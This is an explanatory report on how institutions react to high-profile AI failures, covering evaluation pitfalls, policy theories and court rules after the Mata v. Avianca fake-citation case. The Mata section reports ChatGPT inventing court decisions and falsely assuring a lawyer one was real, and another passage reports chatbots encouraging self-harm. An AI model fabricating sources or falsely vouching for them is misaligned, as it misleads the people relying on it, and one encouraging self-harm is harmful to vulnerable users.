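# How single high-profile AI failures drive institutional countermeasures, and whether the countermeasures work

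## What is a reactive countermeasure, and how can one tell whether it works?

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US federal court fined two lawyers and their firm for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Universities, worried that ChatGPT could write essays in seconds, bought software that estimates whether a language model produced a text. After lawsuits accused US health insurers of letting an algorithm cut off elderly patients' care, the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, sent insurers a memo restating their existing duties.

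A countermeasure is a rule, purchase, ban, penalty or memo that an institution adopts to prevent a repeat of something that went wrong. Many are responses to a high-profile failure, meaning a single AI error or misuse that gets wide public attention. A countermeasure is reactive when a recent, publicised event is the main reason for it. The word describes timing and motive, so a reactive countermeasure may well be good, or even overdue. But it is harder to evaluate than most policies because the timing of its adoption isn't random.

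### Five kinds of countermeasure

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to sort responses to AI failures. The researchers took 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, with one news article per entry, and used a language model to extract what anyone reportedly did afterwards. About 6,900 entries mentioned some response. An older list of safety measures, compiled from 13 published frameworks, had no separate categories for many of these responses, including switching systems off, lawsuits and regulatory orders, compensation, and flat denial. More than three quarters of the classified entries contained at least one type of response missing from that list. News articles favour visible acts over less visible engineering fixes, so such fixes are probably more common than these entries suggest. The researchers also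 do not claim that any response was carried through or that it helped.

Most reactive countermeasures in courts, schools, hospitals and journals are bans, detectors, disclosure and certification rules, sanctions, or guidance memos. When they work, they do so in different ways. Hesseling's *Displacement* (1994), a review of crime-prevention studies for the Dutch justice ministry, uses a scheme that applies fairly well here, in which a measure can increase the effort an offence takes, raise the risk of getting caught, or reduce the reward.

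A ban makes an AI tool harder to use. If fewer people use it, fewer AI errors should reach a judge or a patient, provided that people obey the ban and do not turn to shadow use, which is use without the institution's approval or knowledge. An AI-writing detector raises the risk of getting caught, or at least the fear of it, so it may deter some people who believe in it even if its results are inaccurate. Sanctions, such as fines, removal from a case or referral to a disciplinary body, make the consequences of getting caught more severe, but they deter other people only if those people hear of them.

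Disclosure and certification rules require authors to state how they used AI or to certify that they have checked their citations. Readers can use a disclosure to decide what to check more closely. A certification should make the signer check, and it turns a careless mistake into a false statement, which a court can punish more easily. A guidance memo explains or restates duties without creating a new law, so it can only change what people know and how much attention they pay.

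The crime-prevention scheme's assumption that people weigh risks fits AI failures badly. The threat of a fine cannot deter a lawyer who does not know that chatbots invent cases, though a memo or a certification form might inform them. A student who knows the rules and risks breaking them anyway will learn nothing from a memo. The same measure can therefore work for one group and do nothing for the other, and the size of each group is seldom known.

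### What an evaluation needs

The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the manual British ministries use to evaluate their own policies, separates two questions that officials often confuse. A process evaluation examines whether an institution carried out a measure as intended. An impact evaluation examines what changed, by how much, and how far the measure caused it.

To judge a countermeasure's impact, an evaluator needs an outcome that measures harm. The number of essays a detector flags, or of lawyers a court fines, measures activity, which can rise while harm stays the same. The evaluator also needs to know what would have happened without the countermeasure, known as the counterfactual. Nobody can observe that directly, so evaluators use a stand-in, which the UK Government's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* describes as a group or time period unaffected by the intervention. Finally,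 the evaluator needs enough time, as an old case about road deaths shows.

In 1955, 324 people died on the roads of Connecticut, the highest toll of the decade. Two days before Christmas the governor, Abraham Ribicoff, announced that everyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for thirty days on a first offence. Campbell and Ross re-examined the figures in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968). The state did carry out the policy, and licence suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956. By the end of June there had been 22 fewer deaths than at the same point the year before, and Ribicoff declared success. By early September the difference was only one death, 194 against 195. The year ended with 284 deaths, a fall of 12.3 per cent, and Ribicoff declared success again.

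Campbell and Ross had a more basic objection: Ribicoff acted because 1955 was exceptionally bad. An exceptional year is partly due to chance, which usually doesn't repeat itself, so the following year tends to be less extreme whatever anybody does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Deaths rose more than twice as much from 1954 to 1955 as they fell afterward, which suggests that they vary a good deal even without intervention.

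Every reactive policy is open to this objection because each responds to an extreme event. One remedy is to leave the bad period out of the baseline. The statistics website Understanding Uncertainty describes a study of British speed cameras by the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity. The study excluded the three years before each camera was installed, compared later accidents with those from before that period, and allowed for the general trend. Even with these corrections, it estimated a 27 per cent fall in accidents causing death or severe injury.

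The other remedy is a comparison group. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group under a policy with the change in a similar group without it. Connecticut's officials made a rough comparison of this kind when the September figures embarrassed them. Deaths in the state were flat while deaths nationally were up 7 per cent, so they credited the crackdown with about seven points. That reasoning is sound only if Connecticut would otherwise have followed the national trend. Campbell and Ross preferred to compare Connecticut with four nearby states, which made the crackdown look less effective. Death rates fell in all four in 1956, and Rhode Island's fell by more than Connecticut's. But over the next three years Rhode Island's rate climbed while Connecticut's kept dropping, and a rebound from one bad year does not easily explain a gap that keeps widening. Even with four years of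 follow-up and an outcome, death, that authorities count about as reliably as anything, Campbell and Ross concluded only that there had been a sustained fall in deaths, with no unequivocal proof that the crackdown caused it.

Publicity makes the comparison harder still. Campbell and Ross noted that news of the 1955 death toll might have made drivers more careful, and that drivers across the state line might have slowed down too. Both problems seem worse for a famous AI failure. Lawyers in Texas can read about a fine in New York the same day, so a Texas court with no rule of its own is still affected by the news. Comparing courts with and without a rule therefore measures, at best, the rule's effect beyond that of the news.

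Institutions could evaluate their countermeasures more easily if they planned for it. The UK Government manual tells officials to ask, before they launch a measure, what evaluations of similar measures found and whether a pilot is possible. A dean or chief judge who acts within days of a scandal has little time to review past evaluations or run a pilot. Institutions are also less interested in whether a measure works once someone has promised the public that it will. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, mentioned recurring anecdotes of administrators trying to suppress unwelcome findings, and proposed that researchers evaluate policies rather than the administrators.

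### What a count of cases can hide

Much of the evidence on AI failures consists of recorded cases, meaning failures that somebody noticed and logged. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that such counts mix up how widely people use a system, how often its use does harm, and how readily anyone reports the harm. For documents filed in court, one can write the point as an identity:

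recorded cases = documents filed × share made with AI × chance of an uncaught error × chance that the error is found and logged

An uncaught error is one that the author misses before filing. The invented numbers below show a court system before and after a new rule.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Documents filed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share made with AI | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of an uncaught error | 1% | 0.5% |
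| Errors that actually occur | 200 | 200 |
| Chance that an error is found and logged | 25% | 50% |
| Recorded cases | 50 | 100 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that recorded cases have doubled, but there are still 200 errors. Each AI-assisted filing is half as likely to contain an error as before. If the rule caused this, it prevented 200 errors, because 40 per cent use at the old error rate would have produced 400. If people had instead lost interest and the chance of detection had dropped to 12.5 per cent, the same 200 errors would have produced only 25 recorded cases, and the rule would have appeared very successful.

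An AI failure is logged in a database only if someone notices the harm, recognises AI as the cause, keeps a record and passes it on, and the database's editors then pick it up and judge it relevant. Countermeasures directly change the chance that this happens. After a well-known fine, for example, opposing lawyers start checking citations, and the count of recorded failures goes up because of the remedy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, lists related distortions: public attention brings in more reports, companies that spend more on detection find more violations, and the number of lawsuits depends on the legal market as well as on the harm.

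A ban can lower the number of recorded cases even if the use continues, because it turns ordinary use into unsanctioned use. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) observes that people may hide unsanctioned use at school or work, so it is seldom reported however common it is. Slow harms are also rarely counted, because collections built from news and legal reports favour sudden and legally visible events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) acknowledges this limitation for its 1,331 incidents involving children. Richards, Benn and Zilka conclude in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that the best-known database cannot serve as a map of underlying incidents.

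The measures can diverge widely, as Mengesha and colleagues' estimate for American users who turn to chatbots about suicide or self-harm shows. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. The estimated number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose by a factor of 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million. But the total number of conversations on the subject tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell by nearly half, from 60 per cent to a third. The estimate applies OpenAI's figures for its own product to every other chatbot, and when the researchers simulated their uncertainty, nearly a third of the weight fell on "unclassifiable".

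### Displacement

Even if the errors did fall, the harm may have moved elsewhere, which is called displacement. With AI, there are four places to look for it.

Harm moves to another tool when people barred from one chatbot open another, perhaps worse, one. It moves to a subtler error when lawyers stop citing nonexistent cases and start citing real cases for points the judges never decided, which takes far longer to spot. It moves to other people when a detector catches some cheats but also leads to honest students being accused. It is delayed when users behave under scrutiny and relapse afterwards, or when pupils kept away from a tool at school first misuse it at work.

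The idea of displacement comes from criminology. *Displacement* (Andresen, 2010), an encyclopedia entry, credits Thomas Reppetto with the original list from 1976: offenders may change their place, time, method, target or type of crime. Robert Barr and Ken Pease later added a sixth possibility, that a new offender takes over from the old one. They also observed that displacement can be an improvement if the new crime is less serious than the original.

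The evidence mostly contradicts critics who long argued that displacement made crime prevention pointless. Hesseling examined 55 studies that had looked for displacement. Twenty-two found none, and six of those found that crime also fell among neighbouring or unprotected targets. The other 33 found some displacement, but by Hesseling's reading none found that it was complete. A later review, summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a US clearing house for police research, found displacement in 26 per cent of the instances where researchers had examined it and a spread of benefits in 27 per cent.

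In at least one case, displacement was nearly complete. Britain required steering-column locks on all new cars from the start of the 1970s, and new cars fell from 20.9 per cent of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1 per cent in 1973. Thieves moved to older cars without locks, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* reports that the overall theft rate stayed roughly constant. Anyone who counted only thefts of new cars would have wrongly concluded that the locks had greatly reduced car theft.

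There is reason to think that researchers also miss some displacement. Andresen imagines a district where prevention cuts crimes from ten to five, but the other five crimes move to surrounding districts, one each to five of the eight. All five crimes have been displaced, yet one extra crime per district is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Errors scattered across dozens of AI tools and thousands of courtrooms would be at least as hard to detect. Criminologists have also studied changes of time and method less than other forms of displacement, and these are the forms most similar to a relapse after the headlines fade or a switch to another AI tool.

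So the burglary figures do not apply directly to chatbots, but the explanation for them may. Displacement stays limited because changing one's ways is hard, so the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* advises predicting it from the easiest change open to the offender. Switching from burgling houses to robbing banks takes new skills and more nerve, while someone whose school or employer has blocked one chatbot needs only a phone to get around the block.

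## Why does one failure move institutions when many others do not?

In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-generated nude images of its female students were circulating. The police investigation stalled because nobody had recovered any of the images. Even so, New Jersey committed to drafting a new criminal law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. *From Incidents to Insights* includes this case study and also covers a different group of failures, in which governments' use of AI harmed members of the public. In one of them, a Chicago man spent nearly a year in detention on a murder charge that rested partly on audio from ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire. For this whole group, the paper reports only one tagged response, a change in how Detroit's police use facial recognition.

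The severity of the harm evidently doesn't settle which failures institutions react to. The main explanations of what does are all older than ChatGPT.

### Five explanations

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at about the same time. According to his 1998 paper, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, most of them change which issues dominate a policy field. Groups that already wanted change cite the harm and mobilise, while their opponents try to present the event as isolated. Whether a law follows depends on a proposal being ready and on enough political support. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* traces this idea to John Kingdon's work on policy "windows". Birkland's *After Disaster* contrasts the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which ended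 fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over spill clean-up, with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already polarised.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argue in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* that people think a danger is more likely when they can easily recall an example. Some people repeat a vivid story, and others who know little about the matter take the repetition as evidence. People who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. The danger then comes up more often in conversation and in the news, which makes examples even easier to recall. Kuran and Sunstein call this cycle an availability cascade. Activists whom they call availability entrepreneurs try to start these cascades on purpose, sometimes with good results and sometimes with bad ones.

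Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) tries to explain why policy hardly changes for years and then changes suddenly, a pattern it calls punctuated equilibrium. Legislators can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave most of them to small circles of specialists, who tend to share a favourable view of their field. Bad news accumulates without much effect until something damages the field's public image. Outsiders such as courts and rival agencies then take an interest, and policy catches up quickly. The event that triggers the change may be quite ordinary, because its effect depends on how much bad news the institution had been ignoring.

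Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) is about officials' fear of blame, which requires a harm that people think was avoidable and somebody they hold responsible. Officials can therefore avoid blame by disputing the harm, passing the responsibility to someone else, or working in a way that leaves little to blame anyone for, such as following a written protocol, doing what everyone else does or giving up the activity. Several reactions to AI fit this description. An institution that bans AI gives up the activity, and a court that requires certification makes the lawyer who signs responsible for a false citation.

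Institutions that have had no failure of their own often adopt the same measures as those that have. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) argues that organisations in the same field grow alike partly because governments and funders demand it and professionals take the same training from one employer to the next. Organisations that don't understand a new technology also copy others that seem successful or respectable, which is cheap and easy to defend. Once a practice is common enough, adopting it mainly brings legitimacy, whether or not it improves anything.

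Applied to an AI failure, the five theories lead to different expectations.

| Theory | When institutions respond | What they adopt | Where it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing events | Soon after the event, if a proposal is ready | A measure that advocates already wanted | Within the affected policy field |
| Availability cascades | While public talk of the danger is growing | A measure against the publicised danger, whatever its size | Wherever people hear the story |
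| Punctuated equilibrium | In a burst after long inaction | More than the event alone would call for | To several kinds of institution at once |
| Blame avoidance | As soon as somebody could be held responsible | Something visible that shifts or limits responsibility | To officials who fear being next |
| Copying | After a prominent peer acts | A near-copy of the peer's measure | To similar organisations, even those without a failure |

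### Testing the theories on AI

The share of AI failures that draw no response depends almost entirely on what counts as a response. Of the 962 incidents examined in *From Incidents to Insights*, 48 carried a "response" tag, so 95 per cent had no such tag. The database's editors had meant the tag for public statements by the organisations that built or used the system, but only five of the 163 tagged news reports were statements of that kind. Popchanovska and colleagues counted anything that anyone reportedly did afterwards, including apologies and lawsuits. By that standard, only 64 of 1,200 entries (5 per cent) from the same database had no response. Across all three of their collections the share was 29 per cent, though some of the articles without a response did not describe an AI incident. None of these figures measures how often a court, school or hospital adopted a new rule.

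How quickly an institution responds depends on who has the power to act. A judge can issue a standing order alone, and the first one on AI came three days after the *New York Times* story about *Mata*. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT about five weeks after its release without waiting for a notorious failure, which counts against any theory that institutions need one to act.

Self-driving cars fit the theories of focusing events and blame fairly well. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 incidents from 2014 to 2025. Logged incidents surged after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and again after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and both surges faded within six to twelve months. Uber immediately suspended its self-driving operations, and several states investigated. The paper attributes this to the structure of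 the industry, in which a few companies run identifiable fleets under government permits. But the incidents come from news reports, so journalists' loss of interest may explain part of the decline.

With deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, video or audio of real people, there is no such company to call. Abraham and colleagues found that reported incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for the remaining 43 months of data, even after adjusting for media attention and the availability of the tools. Incidents with no known developer or user of the system made up 9.4 per cent of those in *From Incidents to Insights* but 29 per cent of those with tagged responses, which were mostly reactions by victims, campaigners and lawmakers. The paper suggests that people demanded new laws because they had no other recourse. If so, Hood's theory needs amending, because people can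 end up blaming the legislature when there is nobody else to blame.

Lawmakers did eventually act in a burst. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) analysed 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 and found a surge in 2024. By July 2025, 47 states had deepfake laws, and 82 per cent of those laws had been enacted in the previous two years, according to Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* (2025). MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counted 67 new laws in 2025. Baumgartner and Jones would predict a lull followed by a rush, and the spread to nearly every state looks like copying, although Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo describe the bills as fragmented. But the same pattern would appear if legislators had simply responded to a growing problem two years late. The 2024 election may also explain some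 of the surge, since many of the bills concerned political deepfakes.

A cascade can begin when a newspaper overstates an informal source. In 2026, for example, the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the *Guardian* ran a headline that called the post a "study" and described the fraud as "on an industrial scale". Academics, as well as politicians and campaigners, can push an issue. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from before and after ChatGPT's release, and its preliminary finding is that academics steered the debate.

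These examples show only that the theories are plausible, because anyone who looks backwards from a new rule will usually find an alarming event shortly before it. A fair test would take every failure of one type, famous and obscure, and follow each one forward to see which led to a rule. The incident databases are poorly suited to this test. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that they define incidents differently and may therefore capture different events, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that they over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and users. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a bad measure of its fame. *From Incidents to Insights* reports that one prolific contributor to the AI Incident Database stopped searching for more articles when they offered nothing new or when time ran out.

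### When one failure should change minds

Reacting strongly to a single event can be perfectly rational if the event reveals a type of failure that nobody had taken seriously. Suppose a court does not know whether invented citations appear in one of every 100,000 AI-assisted filings or in one of every 100. It gives the higher rate a 5 per cent chance of being right. Then an invented citation turns up among the first 1,000 such filings. At the higher rate, at least one was practically certain. At the lower rate, the chance was about 1 per cent. Bayes' rule, which combines the earlier belief with these two probabilities, gives

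P(higher rate | one case) = (0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84

A single case has raised the probability of the higher rate from 5 to 84 per cent, so the court should now expect about 840 bad filings per 100,000 rather than about 50.

Suppose instead that lawyers had already made a million AI-assisted filings, and that journalists would have reported an invented citation in any of them. At least one invented citation would then have been almost certain at either rate, so the same news story should leave the court's estimate at 5 per cent. How much a famous failure should change anyone's mind therefore depends on how many chances there were for a similar failure to happen and be reported, a number that news stories rarely include.

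*Mata* was probably closer to the first calculation. ChatGPT was six months old when the story broke, and few lawyers are likely to have filed much of its writing by then. The alarm also proved justified. Two years later, *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) pointed to a database of 116 decisions in which courts in 12 countries confirmed that AI had invented material.

A single failure can hint at how often such failures happen and, if investigated properly, explain why it happened. Carl Macrae used the official inquiries into the 2018 Uber death to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. *From Incidents to Insights* cites this case as an exception, because most AI failures never get an official investigation. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) favours collecting incident data systematically and keeping AI rules flexible enough to change as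 adverse events bring new information.

Critics reply that the publicity a failure gets is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Nobody can check this for most kinds of AI failure, but California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with incidents logged from the news, month by month from 2019 to early 2025, and found a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Allowing for late reporting raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The comparison covers how often failures happen, not how severe they are, so it addresses only part of the critics' claim. On severity, a panel speaker quoted in *AI risks are here*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, said that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation".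 That remark rests on experience rather than measurement, though Westfield and Chicago are an example of it.

Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, adds that every precaution creates new hazards, so an institution that guards against the most memorable risk may increase one that nobody is discussing. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to give civil servants more protection from sudden public demands and to set up an accessible scientific database of risks. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, objected to Sunstein's later version of this programme, arguing that disagreements about risk largely reflect what people value and that handing such questions to experts shielded from public pressure hides a political choice. For AI, the programme also faces a more practical problem, because experts who consult the existing incident databases still rely largely on what journalists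 found memorable.

### Why bans and purchases come first

An institution that knows how common a failure is must still decide what to do about it. A school district can block a website in an afternoon, and a university can buy a detector within a term. Redesigning how teachers assess students, or how a hospital checks an algorithm's advice, takes years and money, and when it works, the result is that failures don't happen. An official who has to explain what was done after a scandal will find a ban much easier to describe. New York's limits on junior doctors' hours, adopted after Libby Zion died in a hospital there, have a similar appeal because hours are easy to count.

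The best evidence that the public rewards leaders for responding to failures more than for preventing them comes from outside AI. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US disaster spending with election results. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, even though, by its estimate, a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Deans and judges face different pressures from presidents, so the finding makes a similar pattern plausible for AI failures but doesn't confirm it.

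The direct evidence that institutions prefer quick, visible measures to slow ones is weaker. In the three collections that Popchanovska and colleagues classified, between 34 and 45 per cent of the entries with a response mentioned legal or regulatory action, and 20 to 25 per cent mentioned a restriction on a system or its use. But 30 to 43 per cent mentioned an investigation, which is seldom quick. News articles are also biased towards visible acts, so these shares cannot establish a preference. That would require knowing which options officials considered and rejected.

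A quick measure may also be effective. Abraham and colleagues estimated that the risk from deepfakes fell markedly after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. They found no such fall after later, more ambitious measures, including the EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. The TikTok estimate is fragile because very few deepfake incidents were recorded in 2020, but their explanation is still reasonable. A company can enforce a rule on its own platform, while a declaration does nothing to stop anonymous people who have already downloaded the software.

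## What did courts do after lawyers filed invented cases?

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case, arguing that he had missed the two-year deadline an air travel treaty sets for such claims. Mata's lawyers wanted to reply that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period, and they needed earlier court decisions to support that.

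### How the case went wrong

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel questioned both lawyers under oath and pieced together what had happened. Steven Schwartz, who had about thirty years' experience, all of it in state courts, did the research. His firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and thought it was a kind of super search engine. He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. When he then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT made them up.

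Schwartz had no right to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing on 1 March under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cited cases. LoDuca passed this reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the filing. In April Castel, who had also searched for the cases without success, ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca asked for more time and lied about the reason, saying he was on holiday when it was Schwartz who was away.

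On 25 April the lawyers gave the court excerpts that ChatGPT had written. These carried docket numbers and the names of real judges, but they had oddities that a close reader would have noticed. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* begins as a claim over a man's death, becomes a passenger's claim over being turned away from an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. Another decision cites itself as precedent. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that he could find the case in the standard databases. The lawyers did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May, three weeks after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned.

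In June Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision. He did not order an apology, because he thought a compelled one would not be sincere. In setting the amount, he considered the publicity, the lawyers' clean disciplinary records and the AI training their firm had already arranged. He wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had told the truth in March or April.

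Castel could rely on an existing rule. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court paper certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the paper, after which carelessness is enough to justify them. When a judge acts on his own initiative, as Castel did, the appeals court above him requires bad faith. Castel found bad faith in LoDuca's failure to check anything and in false or misleading statements by both LoDuca and Schwartz. He wrote that poor and sloppy research by Schwartz would have been merely unreasonable.

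### The first standing orders

Other judges acted before Castel's decision. On 30 May 2023, Brantley Starr in Texas issued the first standing order on AI. A standing order is a judge's general instruction to everyone who files in that judge's court. Three more judges followed by 8 June. Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) compared the texts of these orders in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* The table adds three later measures.

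| Judge or court | AI covered | What the filer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Starr, Northern District of Texas | Generative AI | Certify, on entering a case, that no filing will contain AI-drafted text or that a person will check such text against print reporters or traditional databases |
| Baylson, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Any AI | Disclose any use and certify that every citation is accurate |
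| Fuentes, Northern District of Illinois | Generative AI | Name the tool and explain how the filer used it |
| Vaden, Court of International Trade | Generative AI | Identify the program and the passages, and certify that no confidential business information leaked |
| Western District of North Carolina | AI in general, with exceptions | Certify with every brief that AI did not help prepare it |
| Northern District of Texas, Rule 7.2(f) | Generative AI | Disclose use on a brief's first page, and identify the passages if the judge asks |
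| Wang, District of Colorado | Generative AI | Attach a certificate of use or non-use to every filing, signed by everyone who helped draft it |

Judges responded to the same event in quite different ways. Vaden was worried about trade secrets, and his order would not catch an invented case. Fuentes required lawyers to disclose their use of AI and reminded them that he would treat their signatures as a promise that they had read what they cited. Within a month, courts in Manitoba and Yukon had also told lawyers to disclose their use of AI.

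An order in western North Carolina comes closest to a ban. It requires lawyers to certify that they prepared each brief without AI, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, but exempts AI built into standard research services such as Westlaw. In northern Texas, where Starr issued his personal order, the whole court now requires lawyers to disclose AI use on the first page of a filing (Yeary, 2026). Yeary also mentions a Judge Kang, who tells lawyers to use AI only with competent training but does not require them to certify that a person has proofread the result.

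The strictest paperwork rule is probably the *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. It requires a certificate even from people who used no AI. Anyone who did use it must certify that someone personally checked the AI-drafted language and that the citations refer to real authorities.

### Are special orders necessary?

Grossman and Brown, both academics, and Grimm, a retired federal judge, sympathised with the judges but thought the orders were a mistake, mainly because the orders repeat existing duties. A lawyer who files an unchecked citation from a chatbot already violates Rule 11, as well as professional rules on competence and honesty towards courts, and can lose the licence to practise. They questioned what another order from a single judge would add if those rules and penalties did not deter someone.

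Grossman and colleagues also found the orders vague about whether lawyers must disclose polishing a brief with Grammarly or searching a legal database that has AI features. Baylson's order, which covers AI used "in any way", seems to include both. Disclosure can also reveal how a lawyer prepared a case, which US law normally keeps from opponents. And because every judge may want something different, lawyers must look up each judge's requirements or risk a sanction. Grossman and colleagues expected a cautious profession to respond by avoiding tools that could save clients money and help people who cannot afford a lawyer. That prediction is plausible, but they offered no measurements to support it.

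Judges who favour special orders reply that the orders warn and educate lawyers. Starr's order explained that chatbots make up quotations and citations. *Mata* partly supports this reply. Schwartz testified that it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent a case. He would not have learned that from Rule 11, but he might have learned it from a sentence on the judge's web page.

LoDuca's case is harder for defenders of certificates to answer because he signed under penalty of perjury without checking anything, and it isn't obvious that another form would have changed his habits. A form that asks specifically about citations might get more attention than a general oath, but nobody knew in 2023 whether it would.

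Grossman and colleagues objected to individual judges imposing their own disclosure and certification requirements. If a court wanted a rule, they preferred that it adopt one for all its judges after public comment. They saw no harm in warnings, which they suggested courts post on their websites, and they even accepted disclosure by self-represented litigants (people without a lawyer).

The claim that Rule 11 is enough seems too strong in one respect. In some courts, a judge who considers sanctions without a request from the other side must find bad faith, so a lawyer who carelessly files an invented case and admits it at once may escape a Rule 11 sanction. The court could still punish a false certificate, so certification can add legal force in those courts even if it never makes anyone more careful.

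A warning becomes less useful once everyone has heard it. Law360 reports that Fuentes later withdrew his order, which he had come to consider unnecessary and slightly burdensome. Wang's order is still in force and has survived a challenge. A plaintiff argued that it compelled speech, violated due process and intruded on his preparation of the case, but the court found all three arguments meritless, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

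### A rule proposed and dropped

In its *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5TH CIR. R. 32.3*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate much like Starr's and invited comments until 4 January 2024 before deciding whether to adopt it. Filers would have declared either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output for accuracy.

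The Fifth Circuit's proposed AI rule drew thirteen comments, and lawyers mostly disliked it. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) reports that a federal judge in Texas was among the objectors. The Institute for Justice (2024), a public-interest law firm, called the court's attention to AI "sensible and timely" but opposed the disclosure requirement as drafted.

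In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit decided against a proposed rule amendment on AI use, according to King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024). It instead posted a notice, quoted by Bloomberg Law, reminding lawyers that they must check their filings and that "I used AI" would be no excuse.

A month later the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, took much the same approach in its Formal Opinion 512, a guidance memo that creates no new duty. It explains that competence includes a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do, and that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter confidential information into a tool that may reuse it. They must also correct false citations, supervise colleagues who use AI, and bill only for time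 they spend. In 2024, Florida's Supreme Court similarly added references to generative AI to the official comments on its existing conduct rules.

Some trial courts within the Fifth Circuit did not follow its example. Besides northern Texas, the Eastern District of Texas has a local rule on AI, which it moved to revise in October 2025, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025). A lawyer in Texas could therefore be subject to a disclosure rule in the trial court but not on appeal.

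### Heavier penalties

By 2025 some judges had concluded that reminders and small fines weren't enough. In June the High Court in London ruled on two cases together, under the name *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing dispute with a London council. A judge had already ordered payments of £2,000 each from the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her. In the other, 18 of the 45 authorities cited in a claim against a Qatari bank did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research by his client. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court, but chose not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior. It also said that guidance alone had proved insufficient, and warned that the worst cases could lead to a police investigation.

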